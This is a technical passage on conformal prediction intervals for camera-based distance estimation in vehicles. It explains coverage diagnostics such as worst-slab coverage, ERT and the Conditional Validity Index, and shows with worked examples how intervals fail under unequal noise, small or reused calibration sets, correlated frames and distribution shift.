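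Sluijterman and colleagues also built a more realistic simulation from a dataset of Boston house prices. They fitted one model to the prices and another to the squared residuals, treated these as the true curve and noise variance, and generated new prices from them. In most repetitions, the average coverage of nominal 80% intervals was about right. But for almost every house, coverage was too high or too low, typically by 17 or 18 percentage points.

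A third simulation had few training data in the middle of the input range. Average coverage was closer to the nominal 80% with dropout (83.1%) than with the bootstrap (86.8%). But the dropout estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that matters most on unfamiliar inputs, was smaller where data were scarce and larger where they were plentiful, the reverse of what it should be. The test set also had few points in the sparse region, so the fault barely affected average coverage.

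With real images, engineers can't photograph the same road scene 100 times with fresh noise in each picture, so they have to pool cases that are similar in some respect and measure coverage within each pool.

### Coverage by named group

The most direct way to find these failures is to group test cases by recorded conditions such as range, weather or object class. The following invented example has 1,000 test cases and 90% intervals.

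| Weather | Test cases | True values outside | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 42 | 94% |
| Rain | 200 | 34 | 83% |
| Fog | 100 | 24 | 76% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ways to condense such a table. Feature-stratified coverage is the lowest coverage of any group, here 76%. The coverage gap is the mean distance from the nominal level, here (4 + 7 + 14) / 3 ≈ 8.3 points. This mean weights fog and clear weather equally, although clear weather is seven times as common. Weighting each group by its share of cases gives 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 14 = 5.6 points. For assessing safety, the full table is more useful than any of these measures, as long as it includes the number of cases and separate drives in each group. If all 100 fog cases come from two drives, the 76%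 may be due to one unusually bad drive.

Grouping cases reveals failures only under conditions that somebody thought of and recorded. Combining conditions also leaves few cases in each group. Five distance ranges, four kinds of weather, three object classes and two light levels make 120 groups, with about eight cases in each. Even if the intervals' true coverage is exactly 90%, a group of eight has a 3.8% chance of three or more true values falling outside them. Four or five of the 120 groups would show coverage of 63% or less by chance. A short list of groups, fixed before anyone sees the results, avoids most of this problem.

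Grouping by the true value is misleading. Braun and colleagues give the example of a standard Gaussian outcome with a correct 90% interval. If an engineer groups together the extreme outcomes that fall outside the interval, coverage in that group is zero. Similarly, a group of cars with unusually long true distances will contain disproportionately many whose distance the network underestimated. Range groups should therefore use the predicted distance, which is available to the vehicle when it outputs the interval.

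### Coverage by interval size

When interval width varies between inputs, an engineer can sort the test cases by width, divide them into groups (ten, for example) and compute coverage in each. Low coverage among the narrowest intervals means the method was overconfident in those cases. This grouping needs no weather records or other labels, so it suits images, which each contain thousands of pixel values.

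*Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) uses such a check for intervals around individual pixels. If 10% of the pixels may lie outside their intervals, a method can meet its target by covering the easiest 90% with very narrow intervals and missing all the hardest pixels. In a depth image, those pixels might all belong to one thin pole or a distant pedestrian.

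A fixed interval has the same width in every case, so this check fails for the same reason as the ENCE, as do measures of correlation between width and coverage. Engineers can still sort the cases by another number that may be related to difficulty, such as the predicted distance or the disagreement among several networks.

### The worst slice

A computer can also search for bad groups that nobody has named. Worst-slab coverage, which Braun and colleagues describe and test, looks at slices between two parallel planes in the space of inputs:

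1. Describe each test case by d numbers, such as predicted distance, image brightness and box height, which form a vector x.
2. Pick a direction v at random and compute the weighted sum vᵀx for every case.
3. Consider every slab a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b that contains at least a set share δ of the cases, for example 10%, and find the one with the lowest coverage.
4. Repeat for many directions and report the lowest coverage of all.

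In the fog example, the search could find the problem without weather labels if contrast was one of the d numbers. The minimum share δ prevents the search from picking out just a handful of failures.

A long search will always find a slab that seems to have low coverage, even if true coverage is 90% at every input. Measured coverage varies by chance from slab to slab, and the search selects the slab where it is lowest. The expected minimum is therefore below 90%, and it falls further as the number of dimensions grows.

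Braun and colleagues measured this effect on generated cases with eight input numbers. They gave each case an ideal interval, so true coverage was 90% everywhere. With 1,500 test cases, worst-slab coverage averaged 79%. In a slab of 150 cases chosen beforehand, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, so 79% would look like overwhelming evidence of a failure. When the intervals had real coverage failures, worst-slab coverage was 74%, not much lower. Even with 50,000 cases, the search still reported failures that did not exist.

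One simple safeguard is to search for the worst slab on half of the drives and measure its coverage on the other half, which played no part in choosing it. Another is to shuffle the "inside" and "outside" results randomly among the test cases, repeat the shuffle and search several hundred times, and see how low the minimum coverage falls when no real pattern exists. With road data, the shuffling has to preserve the grouping by drive, because failures in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.

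### Training a second model to predict the failures

Slabs and clusters are crude ways to guess where intervals fail. A more recent approach trains a second model, h, to predict the failures from the input. For each test case, let Z = 1 if the interval contains the true value and Z = 0 if it doesn't. The model h estimates the probability that Z = 1. If coverage is 90% at every input, no model can do better on new cases than predicting 90% every time, so if h does better, the failures depend on the input.

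Braun and colleagues turn the improvement into a family of measures called the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. With a loss ℓ that penalises poor probability predictions, the estimate is

ERT(h) = (1/m) Σ [ ℓ(1 − α, Z_i) − ℓ(h(x_i), Z_i) ],

which is the average loss from always predicting 1 − α, minus the average loss of the second model. The second model must not learn from the cases on which it is scored. Braun and colleagues therefore divide the test set into five parts, train on four and score on the fifth, and repeat this until they have scored every part.

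The choice of loss determines what the measure estimates. Let p(x) be the true coverage at input x, and 1 − α the nominal coverage. The L1 version, which Braun and colleagues recommend as the default, estimates the average distance between the two, |p(x) − (1 − α)|. The L2 version uses the squared error (Z − h)² and estimates the average of (p(x) − (1 − α))². The KL version uses the logarithmic loss and estimates a divergence between p(x) and 1 − α.

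Working through the L1 loss reveals a simple calculation. The second model divides the test cases into those where it expects coverage below 1 − α and those where it expects coverage above. If w is the share of cases in each group and c the measured coverage there, then

L1-ERT(h) = w_low (1 − α − c_low) + w_high (c_high − (1 − α)).

The first term measures undercoverage and the second overcoverage. In the weather example, a good second model would put rain and fog in the low group, which has 300 cases and a coverage of 80.7%. Undercoverage is then 0.3 × 9.3 = 2.8 points, overcoverage in clear weather is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points, and the L1-ERT is 5.6 points, or 0.056. If the second model had fitted a pattern that was only noise, coverage in both groups would be 90% apart from chance, and the terms would average out near zero. Braun and colleagues checked the separation by testing intervals with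 90% coverage everywhere against a target of 80%. They measured overcoverage of about 0.10 and undercoverage of about zero, the correct values.

Their main test used the artificial cases with eight input numbers. Only the first input affected the noise, which was lowest in the middle of that input's range and highest at both ends. The table compares a fixed interval, calibrated on 3,000 cases, with the ideal interval, which has 90% coverage everywhere. The test set had 1,500 cases.

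| Measure | Fixed interval | Ideal interval |
|---|---|---|
| L1-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| L2-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Coverage gap between clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage of any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |

For the fixed interval, the L1-ERT of 0.091 was close to the true average distance from 90%, which was 0.098. The clusters hardly distinguished the two cases. An algorithm formed them from all eight numbers, seven of which were irrelevant, so each cluster mixed inputs with low and high noise. A small negative value like −0.005 is possible because the second model can do slightly worse than the constant prediction.

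### The Conditional Validity Index

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, start from the same idea but use the second model's output directly. They build the intervals on one half of the data and train the second model on the other half. They then adjust its probabilities to match observed frequencies, and repeat the procedure over five random splits. Writing η̂(x) for the resulting estimate of coverage at input x, they define the Conditional Validity Index as

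CVI = (1/m) Σ |η̂(x_i) − (1 − α)|.

The index is the sum of two parts. The undercoverage risk, CVI_U, averages the shortfall max(0, (1 − α) − η̂(x_i)) over all cases, and the overcoverage cost, CVI_O, averages the excess in the same way. When average coverage is 1 − α and the coverage estimates are accurate, the two parts are equal because the shortfalls and excesses cancel out in the average.

Two further numbers describe the shortfall. The undercoverage rate is the share of cases whose estimated coverage is below (1 − γ)(1 − α), where γ is a small tolerance that excludes trivial deviations. The conditional mean undercoverage (CMU) is the average shortfall among those cases. A CVI_U of 0.02 could mean that 20% of cases have 80% coverage, which gives a CMU of 0.10, or that 2.5% of cases have 10% coverage, which gives a CMU of 0.80. The difference is large for a vehicle because the second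 situation is a rare condition in which the intervals are nearly always wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested the index on simulated data, where they could compute the true coverage at every input. They used 2,000 cases to rank nine interval methods by CVI, then compared this ranking with the true one. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was between 0.78 and 0.90 across the four simulated settings, with lower values in settings with heavy-tailed noise. On nine real datasets, the predicted coverage probabilities typically differed from observed frequencies by less than one percentage point on average.

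In their bicycle rental example, a fixed interval for the number of bicycles rented per hour had close to 90% coverage overall. The second model's estimates varied widely between inputs, and plotting them by hour of the day showed clear undercoverage in the morning and evening rush. Demand varies more at those hours, so the fixed interval was too narrow.

Zhou and colleagues also used the index to choose between interval methods. On real data, they judged the choices by worst-slab coverage, and the chosen methods did well. This is modest support for the index because worst-slab coverage can be low even for ideal intervals, although this bias matters less when comparing methods on the same data than when judging a method's coverage in absolute terms.

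Random errors in the second model's estimates, η̂, push the CVI up because it averages absolute values, so it can indicate a problem where none exists. The ERT compares predictions with results not used to train the model, so random errors make the predictions worse and push it down. The ERT is therefore the more conservative measure of whether a failure is real.

### What a weak second model misses

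A low ERT or CVI can mean either that coverage is even or that the second model failed to detect uneven coverage. Braun and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, no second model can give an ERT above the true value, but a poor one can give an ERT far below it.

They compared several kinds of second model on the eight largest regression datasets of a standard collection, always with fixed-width intervals. They scored each model by the share it recovered of the highest ERT any model found on the same dataset, averaged over test sets of different sizes. Predicting from clusters recovered 34% of the L1-ERT and 10% of the L2-ERT. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered 69% and 46%. The best model, a large pretrained network for tables, recovered 73% and 54%. The L1-ERT is easier to estimate because the model only has to place each input's coverage probability on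 the correct side of 90%, while the L2-ERT also requires the probability itself to be right.

Logistic regression, a simple model that combines the inputs in a weighted sum, failed badly in one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, where the true relation was nonlinear. Suppose intervals fail in dark images taken at night and in bright images taken in low sun, but work well in between. With brightness as its only input, logistic regression can predict coverage that rises with brightness or falls with it, but not coverage that rises and then falls. It would predict roughly 90% coverage everywhere, and both failures would go undetected.

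The amount of data is another limit. Zhou and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 800 cases for ordinary regression problems with 90% intervals, which gives the second model about 80 failures to learn from. At 99% coverage, the same 800 cases would contain only about eight failures. In cross-validation, if frames from one drive appear in both the training and scoring parts, the second model can learn to identify the drive and predict its failures, even if nothing about the road or weather caused them. Keeping all frames from a drive in the same part prevents this.

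Both groups tested their measures on tables of numbers rather than camera images. For images, Braun and colleagues suggest using either a good image classifier or an existing network that summarises each image as a list of numbers. How well this works for driving has not yet been shown. A network trained to recognise objects may discard signs of a dirty lens or a slightly rotated camera, and the second model could not then link failures to them. The second model also cannot learn about conditions missing from the test set, so if nobody drove in snow, none of these diagnostics will reveal a failure in snow.

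## Why can a fixed interval fail even when new inputs resemble the validation data?

A fixed interval from the quantile recipe can have exactly the stated coverage on average and still miss the true value for most of the distant vehicles a camera detects. Unequal noise does not lower this recipe's average coverage, but it concentrates the failures on the noisier inputs. The standard-deviation recipe does not guarantee average coverage, and unequal noise can push that coverage below the stated level. Both recipes can also fall short when engineers take the residuals from unsuitable data, even if the roads, weather and camera stay the same.

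### What the quantile recipe guarantees

The half-width q in the quantile recipe is the k-th smallest of n absolute residuals, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With nine cases and α = 0.1, k is nine, so q is the largest of the nine residuals. A new true value then lies outside its interval only if its residual is the largest of all ten. If the ten cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest residual, so the new value has a one in ten chance of lying outside its interval.

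The general proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives in a few lines, has the same form. Rank the new residual among all n + 1. Under exchangeability, and without ties, every rank from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely. The interval contains the true value exactly when the rank is k or lower, so

P(y ∈ C(x)) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties between residuals can only raise this probability. The ranking includes the new residual, while the recipe computes q without it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the new residual is among the k smallest of all n + 1 exactly when it is no larger than q, the k-th smallest of the other n.

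The argument uses only the order of the residuals, so the method needs neither Gaussian errors nor an accurate network. The method does require that the calibration cases were not used to build the network. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) adds that the training data need not come from the same distribution as the rest of the data. An engineer can therefore train a network on simulated images and calibrate it on real ones.

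The probability in this guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and over all new inputs. Coverage can be much lower for a particular calibration set or a particular kind of input.

### Near and far objects

Suppose 90% of the objects that a camera detects are near, with distance errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The other 10% are far, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The errors in both groups are Gaussian with mean zero, and new objects come from the same mixture as the calibration objects. With plenty of calibration data, the 90% half-width q is the solution of

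0.9 × P(|Z| ≤ q / 0.5) + 0.1 × P(|Z| ≤ q / 2) = 0.9,

where Z is a standard Gaussian number. Trying different values gives q ≈ 1.01 m. For near objects this is 2.02 standard deviations, which covers 95.7% of them. For far objects it is only 0.51 standard deviations, which covers 38.7%. The average is 0.9 × 95.7% + 0.1 × 38.7% = 90.0%, as the guarantee requires.

Among 1,000 objects, about 39 of the 900 near ones and 61 of the 100 far ones have true distances outside their intervals. In these failures, the true distance lies outside the interval by an average of 1.3 m for far objects, compared with 0.2 m for near ones. Half of the failures are on the dangerous side, so about 31 of the 100 far objects are closer than the lower end of their interval.

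The fixed interval would look better than the correct intervals if they were compared only on average width and average coverage. The correct 90% intervals would be ±0.82 m for near objects and ±3.29 m for far ones, with a mean half-width of 1.07 m. The fixed interval is slightly narrower than that and has the same average coverage. However, it has a worse interval score, 3.7 compared with 2.7 for the correct intervals (lower is better).

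Larger errors on far objects would barely widen the fixed interval, because q doesn't depend on how far the largest residuals lie beyond it. If the standard deviation of errors on far objects were 10 m instead of 2 m, the half-width would rise only to 1.27 m, and coverage of far objects would drop to about 10%.

Raising the nominal coverage captures more far objects but widens the interval unnecessarily for near ones. For 99% coverage, the half-width is 3.29 m. This interval still misses 10% of far objects, which make up nearly all the remaining failures, and is four times as wide as the correct 90% interval for near objects.

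### The standard-deviation recipe in the same example

This recipe pools the two groups into one standard deviation,

s = √(0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 2²) = √0.625 ≈ 0.79 m,

and multiplies it by the Gaussian factor for the chosen level. The coverage of each group follows from dividing the half-width by that group's own standard deviation. At 99%, for example, the half-width is 2.576 × 0.79 ≈ 2.04 m. That is 4.07 standard deviations for near objects, which covers practically all of them, and 1.02 for far objects, which covers 69.1%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 69.1% = 96.9%.

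| Nominal coverage | Half-width | Near objects covered | Far objects covered | Overall coverage | Miscoverage ÷ stated α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.30 m | 99.1% | 48.4% | 94.0% | 0.6 |
| 95% | 1.55 m | 99.8% | 56.2% | 95.4% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 2.04 m | 100.0% | 69.1% | 96.9% | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 2.60 m | 100.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 19 |

The 90% intervals are wider than necessary because the few far objects contribute most of s. At 99%, errors fall outside the interval about three times as often as the stated 1%, and at 99.9%, about nineteen times as often as the stated 0.1%. The errors in each group are Gaussian, but their mixture has heavy tails. As with Laplace errors, a test of overall coverage at 90% or 95% would not detect the problem.

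With this recipe, unequal noise alone can therefore make the intervals overconfident on average. The quantile recipe avoids that, but it needs enough data for the chosen level. At 99.9%, it needs at least 999 calibration cases to give a finite interval.

### Why one width cannot suit both groups

Lugosi and Matabuena (2025), in *Conformal and kNN Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Algorithms in Metric Spaces*, define homoscedasticity in a way that shows what a fixed interval needs. For a single number such as distance, let m(x) be the mean of the true value at input x. The noise is homoscedastic if

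P( |y − m(x)| ≤ r | x ) = φ(r),

with the same function φ for every x. If the network predicts m(x) accurately, the left-hand side at r = q is the coverage of the fixed interval at input x. Coverage is then equal at all inputs and all nominal levels only if the noise meets this definition. In the example, the left-hand side at r = 1.01 m is 95.7% for near objects and 38.7% for far ones. Zou, Zhu and Nan (2026), in *Conformalized Percentile Interval*, trace the uneven coverage of such intervals to the same cause, which is that they rely on one distribution of residuals for all inputs.

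More calibration data from the same mixture does not help, because it only makes the 1.01 m estimate more precise. A better network helps if it reduces the errors on far objects, but coverage stays uneven as long as the two groups have different error sizes.

The guarantee limits how low coverage can fall within a group, but only for large groups. If the overall miscoverage rate is α and every failure falls in a group that makes up a share w of all cases, that group's miscoverage rate is α/w. With 90% intervals, a group containing half the cases has at least 80% coverage, and a group containing a fifth has at least 50%. A group containing a tenth or less can have zero coverage. If fog accounts for 5% of driving, for example, intervals with a 90% guarantee can fail every time in fog.

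The guarantee does not separately limit failures on the dangerous side. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version that does, which computes a quantile for each direction and allows a miss rate of α/2 on each side. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the engineer sorts the signed residuals in ascending order twice, once with overestimates positive and once with underestimates positive, and takes the 951st value from each list. The average rate of dangerous failures is then at most 5%, although far objects may still account for most of them.

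### Residuals from the training data

Average coverage also falls if engineers compute the width from training residuals, because the new residual then tends to rank higher than the others.

Coverage can fall to zero. In *Predictive Inference with the Jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) generated 100 training cases with d input numbers each, fitted a linear model by least squares, and aimed for 90% coverage. Once d reached 100, the model fitted every training case exactly, so all training residuals were zero and the intervals had zero width and zero coverage.

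The loss of coverage is already large at d = 50. The noise in this simulation has a standard deviation of 1, so standard least-squares formulas give a standard deviation of √(1 − 50/100) ≈ 0.71 for training residuals and √(1 + 50/49) ≈ 1.42 for errors on new cases. An interval of ±1.645 × 0.71 ≈ ±1.16 therefore covers only about 59% of new cases. A large neural network that fits its training images almost exactly can lose coverage in the same way.

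Barber and colleagues found that held-out residuals kept coverage at 90% for every d they tried, but this left only half of the cases for training. Their own method, the jackknife+, doesn't require setting data aside. It refits the model n times, leaving out a different case each time, and records the residual of the omitted case. For a new input, it combines these residuals with the predictions of all n models. The method guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% for nominal 90% intervals, but its coverage in the simulation stayed close to 90%.

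An older version, the jackknife, places the same residuals around the prediction of a single model fitted to all the data. Its coverage fell to about 50% at d = 100, where leaving out one case changed the fitted model considerably. A variant of the jackknife+ needs fewer fits because it leaves out whole groups of cases, so ten groups need only ten fits. Even ten fits take a lot of computation for a large perception network, so held-out images are usually more practical.

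### A small calibration set

A vehicle uses an interval computed from a single calibration set. The interval's realised coverage is the share of true values it would contain across unlimited new cases from the same distribution.

If the cases are independent and the residuals have no ties, realised coverage follows a known distribution, whatever the distribution of the errors. Replace each residual by the share of all possible residuals that are smaller. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and realised coverage is the k-th smallest of n such numbers. Its distribution is therefore

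realised coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

with mean k/(n + 1) and a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this result to Vladimir Vovk, one of the founders of conformal prediction.

For 90% intervals, the standard deviation of realised coverage across calibration sets is 3.0 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and 0.95 points with 1,000. With 100 cases, coverage is below 90% for about 45% of calibration sets and below 85% for about one in eighteen. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail gives the frequency of calibration sets with low coverage. Timans and colleagues computed the distribution for calibration sets from three image datasets, and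 their measured coverage agreed with it.

A larger calibration set narrows the spread in realised coverage, but halving that spread takes four times as many cases. Engineers can also choose a stricter level. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to pick the position k so that realised coverage has at most a chosen probability, such as 5%, of falling below 90%. With 100 cases, the engineer uses the 96th smallest residual instead of the 91st, which makes the interval about 19% wider if the errors are Gaussian. With 1,000 cases, the engineer uses the 916th instead of the 901st, and the interval is about 5% wider. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same distribution to correct for small samples.

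Small validation sets can also lower average coverage if engineers skip the corrections for sample size. The plain 90% quantile of 20 residuals is the 18th smallest, which gives an average coverage of 18/21, or 86%. The standard-deviation recipe also falls short because its factor of 1.645 treats s as the exact standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are Gaussian and equally noisy everywhere, its average coverage is about 87% with ten residuals and 89.7% with 100. At those sizes, an unlucky validation set can reduce coverage more than this drop in the average does.

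### A validation set that also chose the network

Developers often use the validation set to compare networks or to decide when to stop training, so they tend to pick a network whose errors happen to be small on those particular cases. If they then compute the interval width from the same data, the choice of network depends on the calibration residuals but not on the new input's residual. The residuals are therefore no longer exchangeable, and the rank argument fails. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, point out that picking the smallest of several valid prediction sets can invalidate the guarantee in the same way.

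Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, quote a limit on the loss from earlier work by Yang and Kuchibhotla. If developers compare M networks on n independent cases and keep the one with the narrowest intervals, coverage is at least

1 − α − ( √(½ ln(2M)) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n ) / √n.

This is a worst-case limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller. For comparison, suppose that all M networks are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. The network with the narrowest interval then has the lowest realised coverage, and the Beta distribution gives the average coverage after selection.

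| Cases | Networks compared | Guaranteed coverage | Coverage if equally accurate and unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 75.3% | about 85% |
| 100 | 100 | 71.3% | about 81% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 85.2% | 88.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 88.0% | 89.2% |

In practice, candidate networks usually differ in accuracy and make many of the same errors, so luck has less effect on which one is chosen. If one network is clearly the best, developers would choose it on almost any validation set, and coverage would hardly fall. With thousands of independent validation cases and a few dozen candidates, coverage will probably fall by one or two percentage points at most.

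Early stopping is a choice of this kind. A developer who trains for 100 rounds and keeps the version with the lowest validation error has chosen among 100 networks, although neighbouring versions are very similar. Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023), in *Conformal Inference is (almost) Free for Neural Networks Trained with Early Stopping*, note that calibrating such networks normally requires more independent data, and propose a method that instead reuses the same held-out data with a correction.

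A separate calibration set restores the guarantee, but using half of 1,000 held-out cases to choose the network and half to set the width raises the standard deviation of realised coverage from 0.95 to 1.3 percentage points. Liang, Zhu and Barber developed a method that avoids this split by including the new case in the selection step, once for each possible true value, so that all n + 1 cases affect the choice of network in the same way. Lowering α to offset the worst-case limit also works, but they found that it often produced extremely wide intervals.

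### Neighbouring frames counted as independent

Frames from one drive resemble each other, which can harm calibration, most seriously when developers split their images at random. Frames from the same drive then end up in both the training set and the calibration set, sometimes a fraction of a second apart. The network has practically seen the calibration images, so their residuals are too small, and intervals based on them can lose almost as much coverage as intervals based on training residuals. Assigning whole drives to one set or the other prevents this.

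Even with separate drives, realised coverage varies more when frames are correlated. In the earlier example, 1,000 frames from 50 drives were equivalent to about 149 independent cases, so the standard deviation of realised coverage is about 2.5 points, compared with 0.95 for 1,000 independent cases. An engineer who relied on the Beta distribution for 1,000 cases would greatly underestimate the chance that a calibration set gives coverage well below the target.

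Average coverage suffers less, unless there are very few drives. In the extreme case, all frames of a drive have the same error. If the calibration frames then come from five drives, their largest residual exceeds a new drive's error only five times in six, so average coverage cannot be above 83%, however many frames each drive contributes. With 50 drives, the limit is 98%, so the quantile recipe can reach 90%.

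*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee for dependent data: coverage of at least 1 − α − η, where η allows for the dependence. Engineers can also recover the original guarantee by drawing one random frame from each calibration drive. If the drives are independent, these frames are exchangeable with a random frame from a new drive. With 50 drives, q is the 46th smallest of 50 residuals, and average coverage is again at least 90%. However, realised coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points, which only recording more drives can reduce.

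## Why does coverage fall when the inputs change?

A fixed interval is based on the errors a network made on its validation data. If the vehicle encounters different roads or weather, or someone moves the camera, the network's errors may grow while the interval stays at ±2.7 m. Average coverage can then drop far below the stated level, even if the interval was set with the quantile recipe and plenty of calibration data.

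### Old width, new errors

Let F(t) be the share of validation cases whose absolute residual is at most t, and let G(t) be the same share for the inputs met in use. With enough calibration data, the quantile recipe chooses the half-width q so that F(q) = 1 − α. Coverage in use is G(q). *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) also expresses it this way, as the new error distribution evaluated at the old threshold. Since q depends only on F, the width stays the same however G changes.

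The width of the intervals can look normal while their coverage falls. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel on several kinds of held-out data. Its method lets the width vary with the input, but the mean width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals while coverage ranged from 91.0% to 37.6%. Coverage was lowest on steels from a source that the training data did not include.

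### Three changes on the road

**More distant traffic.** In the earlier example, where 90% of objects are near, the fixed interval covers 95.7% of near objects and 38.7% of far ones. Suppose the vehicle moves from city streets to a motorway, where half of the objects are far. Coverage becomes

0.5 × 95.7% + 0.5 × 38.7% ≈ 67%.

The network is as accurate as before on each kind of object, but coverage falls by 5.7 percentage points for each additional tenth of traffic that moves from near to far.

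**A moved camera.** Suppose the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation σ of 1.8 m, so the correct 90% interval is ±1.645σ, or ±2.96 m. If the network now overestimates every distance by one standard deviation, coverage is

P(−1.645 ≤ Z + 1 ≤ 1.645) ≈ 74%,

where Z is a standard Gaussian number. Nearly all the failures are on the dangerous side. The car is closer than the lower end of its interval in 26% of cases, compared with 5% before.

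A small camera movement can cause this bias. On a flat road, a point at distance D appears fH/D pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels and H is the camera's height. Suppose a network has learned to judge distance from this gap with a camera 1.5 m above the road. Remounting the camera 6 cm lower shrinks the gap, so the network overestimates the distance to a car 45 m away by about 1.8 m. If the network also treats the horizon's position in the image as fixed, tilting the camera by less than a tenth of a degree has the same effect.

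Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) found consistent errors of this kind in *CHARM3R*, using a driving simulator with several camera heights. As the height changed, the mean depth error shifted in one direction for networks that estimate depth directly and in the opposite direction for models that compute it from the ground plane. Averaging the two estimates within one network improved its performance at unfamiliar heights by more than 45%.

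Fog blurs the edges a network uses to estimate an object's size. If the error in pixel height doubles, the error in a distance computed from that height doubles too. The 90% interval still has its old width, so it extends only 0.82 of the new standard deviations either way. Its coverage falls to 59%, the same as in the earlier table for errors twice as large as stated.

If fog also biased the estimates by 1.8 m, coverage would be about 53%.

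| Change | Coverage of the old 90% interval | Widening needed to restore 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Far objects rise from 10% to 50% | 67% | 2.5 times |
| Bias of one standard deviation | 74% | 1.4 times |
| Noise doubles | 59% | 2 times |

These figures are for 90% intervals. At higher nominal coverage, the same change increases the miscoverage rate by a larger factor. When the noise doubles, the rate rises about fourfold for a 90% interval, from 10% to 41%, and a hundredfold for a 99.9% interval, from 0.1% to 10%.

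### Covariate shift and a changed relation

The motorway is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes but the relation between input and true value, P(y | x), stays the same. Moving the camera changes P(y | x), because the same image then corresponds to a different true distance.

Fog can change either how common certain inputs are or how the input x relates to the true distance, depending on what x includes. If x is the whole image, the fog is part of x, and foggy images have only become more common. If x is only the height of the car in pixels, the relation has changed, because the same x now comes with a wider spread of true distances.

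Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed the effect of covariate shift alone on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear model to a quarter of the records, set the width of a fixed 90% interval using another quarter, and tested it on the remaining half. They then drew a second test set from that half, favouring records with low sound frequencies and a high value of one airflow measurement. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2% on the first test set and 82.2% on the second, which was a different mix of the same measurements. The spread of the noise levels varied with these inputs, and the linear model may also have fitted the favoured records less well.

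In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2023), Barber, Candès and colleagues simulated the opposite case, where only the relation between inputs and outputs changed and the inputs and noise kept the same distribution. They generated 2,000 cases in sequence and, after each one, refitted a linear model and its 90% intervals to all the cases so far. When the coefficients changed abruptly after cases 500 and 1,500, coverage dropped steeply each time and averaged 83.5%. When the coefficients drifted steadily throughout, coverage declined gradually and averaged 83.8%. Refitting did not prevent the loss because the older cases still influenced both the model and the interval width.

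The two kinds of change need different checks. An engineer can detect the shift to distant traffic without labels by comparing the distances the network predicts on the motorway with those it predicted during validation. Under covariate shift, the old calibration cases are still useful, and giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs can restore coverage. If the relation between images and true distance changes, the images may still look normal, and then only new measurements of true distance reveal the change.

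### How far can coverage fall?

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event:

TV(F, G) = max over events A of | P_F(A) − P_G(A) |.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values. Coverage in use can be lower than the guaranteed level by at most this distance between the old and new error distributions. For a fixed interval, the proof takes four steps:

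1. The interval contains the true value exactly when the absolute residual is at most q.
2. This event has probability F(q) under the old error distribution and G(q) under the new one.
3. The distance is the largest difference for any event, so F(q) − G(q) ≤ TV(F, G).
4. Averaged over calibration sets, F(q) is at least 1 − α. Average coverage in use is therefore at least 1 − α − TV(F, G).

Correia and Louizos (2025) derive the bound in much the same way in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. When both distributions are known, the bound can be close to the actual loss of coverage. In the motorway example, the distance is 0.233, so the bound allows a loss of up to 23.3 points, and the actual loss is 22.8. For the biased camera, the bound is 20.7 points and the actual loss is 16.4. For doubled noise, the bound is 32.3 points and the actual loss is 31.1.

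An engineer rarely knows the new error distribution. Estimating it requires labelled cases from the new conditions, and with those the engineer can count how many true values lie outside their intervals. Estimating the distance between the old and new distributions from such cases is also difficult, because two lists of measured residuals rarely share an exact value. A direct comparison therefore gives a distance of 1 even when both lists come from the same source. Correia and Louizos call the estimate impractical without the two probability densities, and instead use distances they can compute from samples. One version needs no labels from the new conditions, but it relies on listing every possible answer, which suits class labels better than measurements in metres.

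Comparing the images themselves usually gives a useless bound. Anyone can tell foggy images from clear ones, so the total variation distance between them is close to 1, and the guaranteed coverage falls to zero. The errors on the two kinds of image may overlap much more. Barber and colleagues stress this difference and state their general bound in terms of residuals:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) Σᵢ TV(R, Rⁱ).

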